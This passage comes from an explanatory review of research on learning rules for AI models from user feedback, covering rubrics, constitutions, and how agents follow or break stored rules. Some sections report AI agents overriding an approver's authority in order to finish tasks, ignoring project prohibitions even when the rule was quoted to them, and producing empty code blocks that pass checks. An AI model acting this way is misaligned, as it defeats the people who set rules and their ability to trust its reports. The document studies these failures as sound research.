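Those counts are not always a reliable way to decide which rules to trust. Jayaram and colleagues expected a lesson that many separate tasks produced to be safer than one that came up once, but one of their best-supported lessons made an agent fail a task it had previously passed.

The lesson was to keep requesting pages from apps that return long lists one page at a time, until a page had fewer items than the page limit. This works if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed it was 20, but the app returned five items per page by default. Because the first page had fewer than 20 items, the agent stopped there and missed everything else.

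The researchers rewrote the lesson by hand. Under the new version, the agent sets the page size explicitly and requests pages until one comes back empty, which works for any default page size. The agent then passed the task, and its completion rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

The count measured how often the lesson came up, and the same model wrote it each time. A model that tends to make a certain assumption can repeat it in every lesson, so ten copies may be little better evidence than one. Ma and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4 kept making the same criticism of a prompt that already addressed it.

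IBM's system can't automatically detect when a lesson is wrong, out of date or contradicted by later experience. Jayaram and colleagues call such a check the system's most important missing part and wouldn't let a system like this update itself unattended without one. Two possible signals are ACE's counters of help and harm and CLIPR's test of new rules against a user's earlier decisions. Both require knowing what happened after the agent applied the rule.

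For personal rules, counting the lessons behind each rule could even favor rules that don't work. Suppose the writer model turns the manager's first complaint into "be concise". The next summary is shorter but still retells the discussion, so she types "too long" again, and the model derives the same rule again. After five complaints, "be concise" has five lessons behind it and looks like the best-supported rule in her file. But four of those complaints came after the rule was in use, which is evidence that it doesn't work.

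## Do different models write and read the same rule differently?

Different models can interpret the same rule differently. If the manager's assistant moves to a newer model, her file of rules stays the same, but the new model may interpret "leave out the discussion" differently from the model that wrote it. A different model might also have written a different rule from the same feedback.

Clifford and colleagues studied both possibilities, using principles that models had inferred from pairwise choices. They argue that a list of principles isn't yet a procedure for making decisions, because whoever reads it still has to work out what each principle means in a particular case and what to do when two conflict.

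### Discoverer, annotator and executor

They split the process into three roles.

- The discoverer is the writer model. It looks at people's choices and proposes principles.
- The annotator applies each principle to a pair of answers. It votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as not applicable.
- The executor uses the whole list to pick one answer. It can be a formula that combines the annotator's votes, or a judge model that reads the principles and both answers and decides for itself.

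Suppose the manager has two summaries of a meeting. Summary A flags a missed deadline but retells an argument about venues. Summary B gives only the decisions, in bullet points, and doesn't mention the deadline. A discoverer has found three principles in her earlier choices.

| Principle | Accuracy on her earlier choices | Annotator's vote |
|---|---|---|
| "Select the summary that flags missed deadlines" | 100% | A |
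| "Select the summary that leaves out the discussion" | 70% | B |
| "Select the summary that uses bullet points" | 60% | B |

A majority vote picks summary B, two to one, while a priority vote, which follows the applicable principle with the highest accuracy, picks summary A. Both methods are reasonable, and the list doesn't specify which to use. A judge model might pick either summary, perhaps for a reason that isn't on the list.

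The choice of annotator can also change the result. Suppose B contains the line "Leeds, because it was cheaper." One model might treat the reason as part of the decision. Another might treat it as discussion and mark the principle as not applicable because, on that reading, neither summary leaves the discussion out. The majority vote would then be a tie.

### The same principles, different decisions

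Clifford and colleagues ran these comparisons on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, with six model setups for each dataset. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4 mini. For each of the 18 combinations, a program chose 30 principles whose majority vote reproduced the training choices well. The table gives each executor's results on held-out choices, first with principles from the original Inverse Constitutional AI method, then with principles from a refined version, ICAI+.

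| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge model and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the choices, and the judge was right more often. Both used the same 30 principles, but the judge could ignore a weak one, settle a conflict, or fall back on its own idea of a good answer. Part of the constitution's apparent success therefore comes from the model that reads it.

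The size of that part is unclear because Clifford and colleagues didn't report how well the judges did without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted people's choices on AlpacaEval slightly better without a constitution than with one.

Judges also fill gaps in human-written criteria. In one example from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two answers about drinking water both met every criterion. The judge preferred the one that better fitted healthy hydration habits, which wasn't among the criteria. In another example, both answers failed a requirement to name a real NFL quarterback. The judge counted how many of the other criteria each answer met and picked the one with four out of five, although the list had no rule for trading off criteria this way.

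One remedy would be to learn an explicit procedure from the training choices. A decision tree does this by checking one principle at a time and branching on the vote, so a person can follow how it reaches a decision. It had the lowest accuracy in the table, and Clifford and colleagues prove a result that may explain why. Suppose *d* principles (an odd number) each vote for A or B. A tree that reproduces the majority vote exactly needs at least

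2^((*d* − 1)/2)

end points. An end point that picks A must have checked at least (*d* + 1)/2 votes for A, since otherwise the unchecked votes could all go to B and reverse the result. At most (*d* − 1)/2 votes are then left unchecked, so the end point covers at most 2^((*d* − 1)/2) of the 2^(*d* − 1) combinations in which A wins. With 31 principles, the tree would need at least 32,768 end points. A tree small enough to read has to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest.

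### How differently models read one principle

To test the annotators, Clifford and colleagues sampled 10 original and 10 ICAI+ principles from each of the six models and had all six models apply them to the same pairs.

| | Different models, original | Different models, ICAI+ | Same model run again, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on whether the principle applied | 82.8% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Agreed on which answer it favoured, if both thought it applied | 72.2% | 73.0% | 80.5% |

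(The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its detailed results show that this is the figure for ICAI+.)

The 72.2% agreement in the bottom row is not high, since tossing a coin would produce 50%. But a model agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore the kind a single model has with itself.

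Much of the remaining disagreement comes from GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model. Pairs that included it agreed on about 66% of votes, compared with about 75% for the other pairs. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9%, nearly as often as the average model agreed with itself. Switching between two capable models would probably change how the manager's rules are applied less than switching to a much smaller model, which some products use for cheap background tasks.

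The instructions may also have made the votes less stable. They told the annotators to be decisive and, when uncertain, to choose the answer that fitted better overall, so even a near tie produced a vote. Models seem much steadier when they check one answer against a specific criterion. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini made each such yes-or-no judgement eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria.

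A consistent reading can still be wrong. On 367 of these criteria, GPT-5 mini matched the experts' verdicts 72.5% of the time. People who weren't experts in the subject matched them only 64.0% of the time, so people also disagree over written criteria.

### Different writers

Clifford and colleagues also compared the principles that two models derived from the same PRISM choices. DeepSeek's principles often concerned relationships and stories, such as showing understanding of the user's concern. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. When a judge model applied each list, DeepSeek's reproduced 65.7% of the held-out choices and GPT-4o-mini's 66.0%. A developer who read only one list could easily mistake it for the only explanation of what people wanted.

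Other evidence on whether models write different rules is mixed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging answers, describes a study in which model-written rubrics were consistent within one model but differed considerably between models. *RUBAS* (2026) found more agreement between models' rubrics for the safety of AI agents. Rubrics by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen model produced broadly similar scoring patterns on 200 examples, and a version that people had revised was generally stricter. Safety criteria for a given task may leave less room for choice than an open question about what people like.

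### Leaving less to the reader

ICAI+, the refinement mentioned earlier, drops weak principles and rewrites borderline ones before anyone uses them. It tests each candidate on up to 100 training comparisons. In most setups, a principle is borderline if its accuracy is between 55% and 65%. The discoverer often rewrites these principles by adding a condition or exception.

The resulting principles were much broader. On average across the 18 combinations, a principle applied to about 50% of held-out comparisons, up from about 17%, and its accuracy rose from about 60% to 62%. The original lists included narrow principles, such as preferring more specific hashtags. A typical ICAI+ principle is to prefer concrete details unless the user has asked for brevity.

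With the better principles, majority voting gained about four points and came within a point of the judge model, as shown in the table of executors. Those principles seem to have supplied some of what the judge had been adding on its own.

ICAI+ did little to make different models read a principle the same way. Agreement on which answer a principle favoured rose by less than a point, and agreement on whether it applied fell by about two points. The exceptions in the rewritten principles also need interpreting. For example, one prefers the most complete essential information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", and two models can easily disagree about how much detail is excessive.

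*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to interpreting laws. In one example, GPT-4 controls an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. A couple want to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 interpreted the laws as requiring it to lock them in. Later, when told that time had passed, it let them out because keeping them longer might do more harm.

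Legal systems can't remove this kind of ambiguity, but they limit it. Legislators amend unclear statutes, and courts follow precedents and accepted methods of interpretation. He et al. tested two similar measures on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. They rewrote the rules on which a panel of models disagreed, and they gave the models instructions on how to interpret rules. Both measures made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

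Even if a panel of models all agree on how to read a personal rule, their reading could be wrong for the user, as GPT-4's reading of the hashtag criterion was for one person in the EvalGen study. He and colleagues also point out that courts can consult records of why a law was passed, while constitutions for AI systems usually have no such record. The manager's original complaint, stored with the rule, could serve as that record.

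### Criteria written by people and by models

RubricBench compares human and model writers directly. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, most of them hard to judge because the worse answer looks better in some way, such as being at least one and a half times as long or having neater formatting. Experts saw only the user's request when they wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for a good response. Two annotators worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer combined their lists.

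Zhang and colleagues then had models pick the better answer with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the experts' criteria.

| Judge model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

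The gap between human-written and model-written criteria was about 27 points for most models and 22 for Gemini 3 Pro. Writing more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% with 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human-written criteria per request.

To separate writing from reading, the researchers also had two people judge 100 of the pairs.

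| Who judged | With human criteria | With Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

On this test, replacing the human criteria with Gemini's lowered the score by about 30 points, whether humans or Gemini did the judging. Replacing the human judges with Gemini lowered it by only 7 to 9 points.

The models often took a request too literally. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so they rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and penalised one that asked for the rate.

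Bad criteria can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on another benchmark in which simple model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

These criteria came from instructions, not from user feedback. RubricBench therefore tests how well a writer anticipates what people will want, and gives little evidence of how well it interprets a complaint. An expert who saw only the request "Summarise this meeting" could not know that this manager wants the discussion left out. A model that had read her complaint might do better than the expert. The gap would probably also be smaller on ordinary pairs, since the researchers chose the pairs in RubricBench to mislead judges.

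Human criteria aren't a perfect standard either. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts that the query doesn't request. Tkachenko and colleagues found that answers that physicians wrote for the medical benchmark HealthBench didn't score highly on its physician-written criteria.

### Attempts to close the gap

One approach is to show the writer model examples of good criteria. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) retrieve human-written rubrics for similar questions and add them to the prompt. They tested this on HealthBench with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, by scoring answers with the model's criteria and with the physicians', then comparing the two rankings. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with examples from similar questions.

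The printed rubrics also include a rule that the judge would apply differently from how the model that wrote it probably intended. Each HealthBench criterion carries points, which are negative for things an answer shouldn't do. The judge adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive points. In one case, a woman in labour at a small rural clinic asks what to do about complications. Without examples, the model gave −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". It presumably meant to penalise answers that suggested home management, but the judge would take five points from answers that rightly avoided suggesting it.

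Five of the ten criteria were reversed, so they deducted points for doing the right thing. They were worth −17 points in total and the other five were worth +17, so a perfect answer would score zero. With examples from similar questions, only one of 12 criteria was reversed, and a perfect answer would score 0.82. The mistake may have been common, because the average score without examples was −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' criteria.

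Rubricon improves the criteria by testing them on sample answers. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics. For each criterion *c*, the system computes

*e*(*c*) = (share of a strong model's answers that meet *c*) − (share of a weak model's answers that meet *c*),

and it keeps the draft with the highest average. It then looks for missing criteria, partly by having a model write poor answers that the rubric might fail to catch. Finally, it removes criteria that weak or evasive answers could satisfy, along with any for which *e*(*c*) is below −0.10.

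On four benchmarks, rankings based on the finished rubrics had an average correlation of 0.428 with rankings based on expert rubrics, compared with 0.364 for the selected drafts and 0.393 for the best competing method. But accuracy on RubricBench was only 59.8%, even though Tkachenko and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores. Adding expert rubrics from other tasks as examples, following RubricRAG, didn't improve results. They suggest that the tasks differed too much, or that their long instructions already covered what the examples would have added.

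Rubricon's filter is based on the assumption that stronger models give people more of what they want. That assumption is reasonable for medical advice but risky for personal taste. If the stronger model tended to write fuller summaries, the filter could discard the manager's rule about leaving out the discussion.

Rubrics written by more recent models still match expert rubrics only partly. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested rubrics by three models, including Claude Opus 5, on HealthBench. Edits that made an answer worse according to the model's rubric also lowered its score on the expert rubric, but edits that made it better according to the model's rubric did not reliably raise the expert score. Such rubrics may therefore be good enough to detect when a system gets worse, but optimizing a system to score higher on them could easily improve the wrong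 things.

The largest gain on RubricBench came from giving the writer evidence of what people had actually chosen. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, start with about 36,600 pairwise preferences and ask a model which criteria would tell the better answer from the worse one. They collect these criteria in a bank and learn how to combine them. For a request *x* and two answers, the method computes

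*F* = Σ αᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ *z*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is a judge model's verdict on criterion *i* (positive if it favours the first answer), *w*ᵢ is the criterion's general weight, and αᵢ(*x*) is its relevance to this request. The first answer wins if *F* is positive. After each round of training, the method looks for pairs that it still gets wrong or only narrowly right, and adds criteria to separate them.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench rose from 59.0% with the model's own criteria to 82.8% with the learned criteria, compared with 83.1% for human criteria. The remaining gap was mostly in safety, where human criteria scored 92.5% and learned criteria 83.8%. The training preferences came from HelpSteer3, which is also a source of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but the shared source may still have made the test easier.

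This method produces criteria and instructions for weighing them, so it leaves less for the judge model to decide than a plain list does. It suggests that models can write discriminating criteria if they have enough feedback. However, the 36,600 preferences came from many people, and one manager would never make that many choices.

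## Why do models break rules they have been given, and does checking help?

A target model can understand a rule and still break it. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens, using corrections from one person who worked with coding agents daily. From about two months of transcripts, they collected 142 cases in which they could match a correction with behaviour that violated it. They set aside 19 tasks for testing and used the other 123 cases to build stores of rules and memories.

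In one correction, the user said the agent had left debug files behind again and should clean up before stopping. In the test, the agent gets a new coding task that doesn't mention cleaning up, and it passes if it leaves no debug files. The 19 tasks contained 29 checks of this kind. The table gives the average for six models.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
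| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with an explicit scope, plus checks on the agent's behaviour | 70.1% |

Agents passed nearly a third of the checks without knowing the preferences, and giving them the rules closed only about a third of the remaining gap. Removing irrelevant rules made almost no difference, so those weren't the problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans but didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task.

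The last condition changes both the form of the rule and the checking, so checking alone may not explain the 16-point gain. The comparison with Mem0 is also uneven, because the researchers wrote the 29 rules by hand, while Mem0 produced its memories from the conversations. The percentages also reflect one person's preferences.

### Agents that know the rule

Agents can lose a rule when software shortens a long conversation, but many violations happen while the rule is still in the agent's context. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces where finishing the user's request meant overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. The software prompted agents to continue whenever they stopped early, which led to more violations. Almost all the violations came after the rule had appeared in the agent's tool results. In most of the runs checked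 for this, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents also broke the same rules more often when they found them in documents than when the user stated them. This could make stored rules less effective, since they often reach the agent in a file.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether four coding agents followed the policies of open-source projects. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it over. One reason is that they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. But even when the researchers quoted the prohibition to them, three of the four never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused only 10% of the time. Quoting the disclosure rule worked much better, raising compliance to 77% for Claude Sonnet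 4.6.

The difference is probably that refusing means giving up the task, while disclosing only adds a sentence. The manager's rule about leaving out the discussion is closer to the disclosure rule, because the agent can obey it and still deliver a summary.

### Many rules at once

If a model follows each of *k* rules with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow every rule 77% of the time when given five rules, but only 36% of the time when given 20.

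Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with between 1 and 12 constraints and checked each constraint with a program. The average pass rate for a single constraint closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

With eight constraints, models met any given one about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures within an answer were close to independent, so choosing constraints that go well together didn't help. GPT-5.5 did best, but even it failed to meet every constraint more than half the time when given seven or more. Twelve of the 15 models reached that failure rate with three constraints or fewer.

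Many of these constraints were word puzzles, such as avoiding a letter, which should be harder to follow than ordinary preferences. Models failed more than a quarter of the time when given only one constraint. They were better at constraints that a single decision can settle, such as including a given word, than at those they had to track throughout the text, such as keeping every word within a range of lengths.

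Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used simpler rules. Most listed words to include or avoid, and five covered things like length and the closing sentence. The table shows the share of answers that broke no rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
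| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

If all 40 rules were equally hard and failures were independent, Sonnet 5's 23.8% rate of following all of them would mean that it followed each one about 96% of the time. Writing the rules as a list, a table or prose made no consistent difference. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and had no clear effect on Sonnet 5. Neither study included the newest flagship models, which can probably handle more rules.

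Judge models can miss broken rules. In its review of earlier work, *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a comparison from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) in which each prompt had ten instructions. A judge model found that 65.7% of answers followed all ten, but a program found that only 21.3% did. *Instruction Capacity* also describes a test in which models had to follow constraints over 50 turns of conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several.

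McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no sign that shorter rule files improve compliance. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction file told the agent to start every function with a particular comment. Compliance was 60.0% when the file had 25 lines and 64.0% when it had 500. The rule's position in the file made no detectable difference, and neither did a second file that contradicted it. The task mattered much more. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, and the odds of it were about 5.6% lower for each further function.

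These results are compatible if compliance depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of work. Most of the extra lines in McMillan's files did not apply to a given function, whereas all of Eliav's rules applied to the same essay. If so, the manager could safely store dozens of rules, as long as only a few apply to a meeting summary.

### Directives, notes and timing

A stored correction can be a note about the user ("The user prefers cleanup of debug artifacts") or a directive to the agent ("Before stopping, remove temporary files"). Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, argue that agents follow directives more reliably than notes. They built five memory systems, each more elaborate than the last, and tested them on 71 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent receives corrections while working on one case, typically a company, and must then apply them to another.

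| System | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No memory | 10% |
| Mem0 | 12% |
| Search over past transcripts | 55% |
| The same, with annotated excerpts | 63% |
| Linked records of past decisions and corrections | 70% |
| The same, plus directives learned from the agent's own tool errors | 82% |
| Directives from errors and users' corrections, delivered when relevant | 95% |

The 82% system gave the agent new directives along with old corrections in their original wording. The agent reliably followed the directives but often ignored the corrections, so Vahdat and Vaezipoor turned the corrections into directives too.

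But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The directives in the 82% system appeared under a heading that labeled them mandatory, and the final system also changed when rules arrived and how it resolved conflicts. The same team built the benchmark and all five systems. Mem0 might also do better with other settings.

Their explanation of why formatting rules go missing is useful regardless of the exact scores. Memory systems usually retrieve stored text that resembles the current request. A rule about how to calculate revenue resembles a question about revenue, but "include USD" has nothing in common with a question about a company called Beta. The manager's rule has the same problem. If she pastes in a transcript about hotels in Leeds, a search for similar text is unlikely to find "leave out the discussion".

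The final system labels each rule as a format or content rule. It gives the agent all format rules at the start. For each content rule, a model looks for the point in the original session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. The system then supplies the rule when a later session reaches a similar point.

Giving an agent a rule at the wrong time can be worse than giving it no memory. One scenario tested whether the agent would apply a correction to a case where it didn't belong. Without memory, the agent passed every time. Three of the four simpler systems scored 0%, the fourth scored 40%, and the final system scored 100%.

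Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried attaching a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested, apparently because the agent sometimes weighed the reason and overrode the rule. Their test mostly measures whether the agent follows the rule, while the reasons in Claude's constitution are meant for situations that rules don't foresee, so the result doesn't count against including those reasons.

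### From a correction to a check

TellOnce, which Zhou and colleagues built, adds checks while the agent works. In one of their examples, a programmer tells the agent, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed."

1. A model reads the message and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction. "Refactor this file" would not count, and neither would a restriction that holds "for this refactor only".
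2. A model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user is rejecting and what is still acceptable. It has to support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user's message.
3. TellOnce extracts the behaviour (keep the reason for a workaround), the scope (this project), the condition (an edit affects such an explanation) and any exceptions (rewording is allowed). It compares the result with the stored rules, then reuses, revises or replaces one of them or adds a new one. It can remove a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.
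4. A model writes a check. This one needs the edited file and the earlier explanation, and it fails if the workaround is still there but the reason is gone.
5. The model also writes three to nine test examples, including at least one where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels agree and the check gives the right result on every example. Otherwise, it can revise the check up to three times.
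6. In a later task, the agent edits a file containing the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." It keeps the retry and deletes the comment. The check fails, and TellOnce asks the agent to restore the reason. "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once" would pass.

If TellOnce has no record of the earlier comment, the result is "unknown", which neither counts as compliance nor triggers a revision. When a rule is clear but no check passes the tests, the agent still receives the rule as guidance. TellOnce doesn't activate a rule when the meaning or scope of a correction stays unclear, so it might learn nothing from "This is too long", which is arguably better than guessing.

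### How much the checks add

Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce on ClawArena, which has long scenarios with changing files, and on the part of MemoryArena about planning group trips. Three simulated users corrected the agent during a learning phase. The researchers then froze its memory and gave it new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent's final output broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

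| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | All TellOnce rules in the prompt | Relevant rules only | With checks, before final repair | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 36.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 44.1 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
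| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna's violations fell by 65 points. Learning the rules and putting them in the prompt accounted for 45 of those points, selecting the relevant rules for 5, checks during the work for 13 and the final repair for 2. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which was much worse at following rules in its prompt, checks and repair accounted for about 16 points of a 30-point drop. On the travel tasks, checks and repair reduced violations by at most 2.7 points.

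Checking helps mostly where a model often breaks the rules it is given. It did little harm to task scores, which stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method. But the results varied a lot between the three simulated users, and in the best case more than a third of ClawArena answers still broke a preference.

A more basic limit is that one model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, wrote the rules, ran the checks and scored the results. If it misinterpreted a preference the same way each time, the scores wouldn't show the error. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation method with the real corrections of five AI researchers. The method was good at predicting when a researcher would object, but its feedback matched the preference behind the objection only 66.8% of the time.

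They also tested parts of the system separately. TellOnce preserved the behaviour, scope and condition of 105 of the 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules. In another test, 19 of 31 rules could not be checked from the available evidence, and TellOnce correctly did not try to check them. Only 8 of the other 12 ended up with a check that passed all its tests. The share of relevant rules selected fell from 93.3% when the library held 47 rules to 80.0% when it held 497. The test of how the system updates existing rules had only 16 cases, so there is little evidence about users whose preferences keep changing.

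### Can a check enforce a misread rule?

A check pushes the target model to follow the rule as the writer model interpreted it. TellOnce tests its checks against the learned rule without involving the user. In the example, the programmer asked the agent to preserve comments, and the writer model added an exception for rewording. Most programmers would probably accept that exception, but if one wanted the comments left exactly as they were, the check would still pass every reworded comment.

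The manager's case is more worrying because the worst rule is also the easiest to check. TellOnce can enforce a word limit with a simple program, but only if the rule applies everywhere and has no exceptions. A program can therefore check "Keep every answer under 100 words", while a judge model would have to decide whether a summary leaves out the discussion. With the program enforcing the limit, even a target model that often ignores rules would have to cut her son's bedtime story to under 100 words.

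*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found similar mistakes when a model turned customer-service policies into rules for a program to enforce. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, but the resulting rule blocked every tool until then, including the two needed for authentication. Another rule would have required the user's approval just to look up a flight's status. Automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop because they couldn't work as written.

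Some bad rules pass such tests because they are technically sound. To find these, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules on records of past conversations. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. A personal assistant could likewise replay its rules on answers the user was happy with. If it had kept old bedtime stories, replaying the 100-word rule on them would show that the rule was bad.

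Checks also tend to enforce what is easy to observe. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes an in-car assistant that must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. A program can read the window positions and list which windows to close. It can also confirm that the assistant asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but it can't determine whether the question was necessary. With these checks, the assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 16 of 30 tasks (53.3%), compared with 15 (50.0%) for the baseline. Models can also satisfy a check without doing what it was meant to ensure. When Vasileva's constraints called for code blocks, 82.4% of the answers that passed contained empty ones.

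A possible safeguard is to translate the rule back into ordinary language. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model describes each formal rule without seeing the original policy, and the system compares the description with the policy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that a similar comparison found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted. Some of these errors made a rule cover more than its source sentence did.

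This works when the source states what its author wants. But "Keep every answer under 100 words" is a plausible translation of "This is too long", so comparing the two might not reveal the error. The manager could spot it if she saw what the rule would do. TellOnce already writes examples of answers that should pass, fail or fall outside a rule. Reviewing two or three of them before the check becomes active would take her a few seconds, and a bedtime story marked as too long would reveal the mistake.

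## What changes when the feedback comes from many people?

The manager can look at a few examples and decide whether a rule matches what she meant. When a rule comes from a thousand people's feedback, no single person can confirm that it matches what everyone meant. Those people may also want different things, so somebody has to decide which wishes to combine and which to leave out. Even if every comment kept its exact meaning, some people would end up with rules they didn't want.

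*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt to turn many people's feedback into rules for a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write the rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on those rules.

### From votes to principles

The 1,002 participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, though all had to know something about generative AI. They used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

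The researchers then turned the statements into a constitution.

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.
2. A program placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divided them into clusters. It found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.
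3. They scored each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated share of each group *g* that agrees with it: GAC(*s*) = ∏ *P*(agree | *g*, *s*).
4. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
5. Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus.
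6. They reworded each statement to begin "Choose the response that...", because Constitutional AI trains a model by having it choose between answers.

The result was 75 principles. One of them started as the statement "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately." The researchers merged it with two others, that the AI should always address itself as AI without trying to deceive and that it should always know it is an AI. The merged statement kept the word "immediately", but the final principle only favours whichever response makes it clearest that an AI wrote it and doesn't deceive.

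The principle drops "always" and "immediately" from the participant's rule. A chatbot that admitted to being an AI only in its tenth message would break that rule, but the principle can't penalise the delay if it is only used to compare two versions of the tenth message. Other absolute rules changed in the same way. "AI should never control humans" became a preference for the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which favours one response even if both are bad.

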